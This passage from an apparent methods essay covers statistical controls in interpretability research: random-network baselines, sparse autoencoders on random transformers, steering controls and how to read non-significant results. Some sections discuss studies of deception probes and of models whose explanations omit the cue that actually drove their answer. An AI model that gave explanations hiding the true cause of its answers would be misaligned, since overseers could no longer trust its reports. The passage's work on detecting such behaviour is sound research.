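Random networks are especially useful when a shuffle would be too easy to beat. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) tested whether the activations of networks that solve physics equations contained quantities such as the steepness of the solution, measured at 20,000 points in space and time. Both the quantities and the activations change smoothly from point to point. Shuffling a quantity's values among the points destroys its smoothness, so every quantity passed a permutation test by more than five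 standard deviations. Shuffling individual tokens within a response has the same problem.

Patil and colleagues instead compared each network with five untrained networks and 15 that had learned other equations. The second group also tests whether any trained network would give a similar result. For the network trained on Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, a probe explained 66% of the variance in one term of the equation. For at least 95% of the comparison networks, the figure was below 8%.

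The test required a network to score above the 95th percentile of the comparison networks. With only 20 comparison networks and the usual way of calculating percentiles, a network can pass even if one of them scores higher. The p-value is then 2/21, or 0.095. Requiring the network to beat all 20 would give 1/21, or 0.048.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. To score an SAE, they took 100 of its features and had a language model describe each one from text that activated it. They checked whether the language model could use the description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from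 incorrectly highlighted ones.

The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that SAE features can look interpretable as long as each token has a consistent vector. Renaming the features, as in the experiment by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, would probably not reveal the problem, because it would spoil the reconstruction for both trained and random networks.

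Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, but features in the later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should. The researchers conclude that high average scores are weak evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) puts the randomness in the SAE instead of the language model. The researchers built three baselines by fixing some of the SAE's weights at random values, or keeping them close to random, and training the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. However, one baseline let each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction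 stayed at 0.8 or more. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length could then come from training, so this baseline is far from random.

Some methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Distributed alignment search looks for a part of a network's activations that plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. It swaps that part between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, the predictions were right for 87% to 95% of swaps in a trained BERT, depending on the seed, and for at most 39% in a random one. One random network can't give a p-value below 1/2, but a gap of 48 percentage points leaves little doubt. The post treats 50% as chance for both networks, which is probably too high for the random one, since it scored well below that.

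### When a random network is the wrong comparison

A fair objection to the dead-salmon experiments is that information in the embeddings still counts. Méloux and colleagues accept this and warn against concluding that most layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so a trained layer can contain plenty of it without beating the null.

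Whether the random-weight null is too strict therefore depends on the claim. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" if a probe can extract it from a frozen model, and "emergent" if probes also do better on the pretrained layers than on random layers of the same design. A label shuffle is enough to support a claim that information is decodable. Someone who wants a working deception detector may not care whether training created the signal, though they should check whether a simple classifier on the prompt's words does just as well.

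A random network can also differ from a trained one in ways unrelated to what the trained one learned. Nadaf rejected random weights as a null for measurements of gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the weights. Gradients in an untrained network can be orders of magnitude larger, so the comparison would mostly reflect this difference in scale. Heap and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the resulting networks resembled the trained model more closely than its actual starting point did.

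### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can also find information that training put in the network but that has no effect on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe relies on it heavily but changing it has almost no effect on the network's output. Shuffling the labels can't detect this, because the output isn't part of the test. The researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

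In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered whether the true answer was yes or no with perfect accuracy. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction, in 1,000 trials at each of four strengths, did not change the rate of truthful answers in an orderly way. The strongest push was only 8.6% of the activations' typical size, so this sweep alone couldn't rule out an effect from larger pushes.

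*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided SAE features into those that only a probe relied on, those that only the model's true-or-false answer was sensitive to, and those that met both conditions. Removing features that met both conditions changed the answer much more often than removing the same number of random features or probe-only features. The probe's weights alone were therefore a poor guide to which features affected the answer.

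These experiments also need a null, because any large enough change to the activations will affect the output. The usual comparison is a random direction, but one drawn uniformly from thousands of dimensions is unlike the directions in which activations normally vary. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) points out that such a direction might disrupt the model more than a real feature does, for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. For a closer match, it uses the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE, at the same strength. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses two controls, a random direction and one from a probe fitted to shuffled labels, and matches both to the real direction in layer, position, strength, sign and size.

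### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The shuffled-label direction can reveal a problem that the random direction misses. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this cue, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations mentioned the expert at most 6.4% of the time.

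The main experiment looked for a direction that represented the cue:

1. Run each question twice, with the expert naming a different wrong option each time, and subtract one set of activations from the other.
2. Use these differences to estimate a vector for each option. The difference between two options' vectors gives the direction from one to the other.
3. On held-out questions, keep the model's answer fixed and remove the part of the activation that lies along this direction.
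4. Measure how far the model's prediction for the start of its explanation moves towards what it would be under the other cue. A score of 1 means as far as if the cue itself had changed.

The vectors predicted the held-out differences with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but it was clearly above zero. It also exceeded the effect of a random direction drawn to match the covariance of the activations, for all three control seeds.

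Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels and refitted the vectors. The resulting directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The rule, fixed in advance, required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%, so the result failed. If the random direction had been the only control, the result would have looked like evidence that the model used the cue.

How the vectors are calculated helps explain the gap between the two controls. Each vector is a weighted sum of the activation differences from step 1, and scrambling the labels changes only the weights. A scrambled direction is therefore still built from how activations respond when the cue changes, while the random direction is based on how activations vary in general. So the failed test shows that most of the effect didn't require knowing which option the cue named, but the effect could still be related to the cue.

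With only three scrambled fits, a permutation p-value could not have been below 1/4. This is one reason to report the share of the effect that the control reproduces.

### Auditing the size of each edit

Edits can differ in size even when every direction has length 1. Removing a direction v from an activation h changes the activation by |h · v|, which depends on how much of h lies along v. For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6) all have length 1. Removing the first from the activation (3, 4) changes it by 3, and removing the second changes it by 4. Removing the third leaves it unchanged, because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

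Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the actual size of each direction's edits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit along the scrambled directions was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as along the real one, so edit size doesn't explain why they did so well. Edits along the random direction were about 1.9 times as large and still had less effect.

The audit also weakened the study's one positive result. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the cue's component with its value under the other cue passed every test. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones, so the larger effect could have come from the larger edits. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the difference in edit size, and didn't rescale the edits after seeing the result.

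The vectors fitted to the real and scrambled labels also came from different patterns of comparisons. Each question links two options, the one the expert named and its replacement. In the real data, these links left the options in up to three separate groups, with no chain of questions connecting one group to another. Scrambling the labels separately for each question created many more distinct pairs and always joined all the options into one group. Renaming the options the same way in every question would have kept the pattern and tested whether the effect depended on using the right pair of options.

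The comparison between cues was also confounded. The model always explained the same answer, so changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. Even a perfect control direction could not separate the two changes.

### What a non-significant result allows

Eftekharizadeh's rule is to conclude only that the effect is "not established" when a test fails. This is a good rule for any experiment with few units, because a high p-value may only mean that the test had little power, as with the sign test on five training runs.

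A confidence interval shows which differences the data can rule out. For the eight prompts from the first section, the two-sided p-value was 0.057, and the interval for the difference between deceptive and honest scores was −1 to 7. Reporting "no effect" would be wrong, because the data are compatible with a difference of 7, the full range of the scores, as well as with no difference.

To claim that an effect is absent or negligible, a researcher should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole interval is below that size. If differences of less than 2 are unimportant, the interval has to fit between −2 and 2. The interval from the eight prompts is twice as wide as that range, so no result with the same spread could have supported the claim.

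*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) shows how misleading a list of non-significant results can be. It compared networks trained on stories, networks trained on code and networks with random weights, and scored how well their activations matched recordings of human brains. These are the results for one of the benchmarks:

| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% interval | p-value after Holm correction |
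|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and random weights | 0.057 | 0.022 to 0.092 | 0.145 |
| Code and random weights | 0.004 | −0.032 to 0.040 | 1.000 |
| Stories and code | 0.053 | 0.046 to 0.060 | 0.0000002 |

Neither type of training was significantly better than random weights, but story training was clearly better than code training. The first and third differences are almost the same size, but the first has an interval five times as wide. Its 2.3 degrees of freedom suggest that there were only about three random networks, with widely varying scores. Adding random networks takes little computation because they need no training.

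Small samples are especially risky when a researcher hopes for a high p-value. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used such a test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, an early attempt to test circuits formally. If a circuit fully accounts for a model's performance on a task, the rest of the model should be useless for that task without it. They removed the circuit and used a permutation test to check whether the remaining network's scores on individual questions were still related to the full model's. A low p-value is evidence that they were, which counts against the circuit. Two other tests checked whether the circuit performed as well as the full model and whether it contained unnecessary connections.

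Two circuits that researchers built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, another passed one, and two passed none. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the first two tests miss a real fault, so a pass might only reflect low power.

They also ran tests in which a circuit needed a low p-value to pass, meaning it had to match the full model's behaviour better than random circuits did. With 100 random circuits and their chosen threshold, it had to beat at least 96. The two circuits that had failed all three earlier tests beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they were far from random even though they didn't meet the stricter definition of a circuit.

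The direction of the test matters most with very few questions. Three questions allow only six pairings of the two sets of scores, so the permutation test can't return a p-value below 1/6. Every circuit would therefore pass the test for independence, including one chosen at random.
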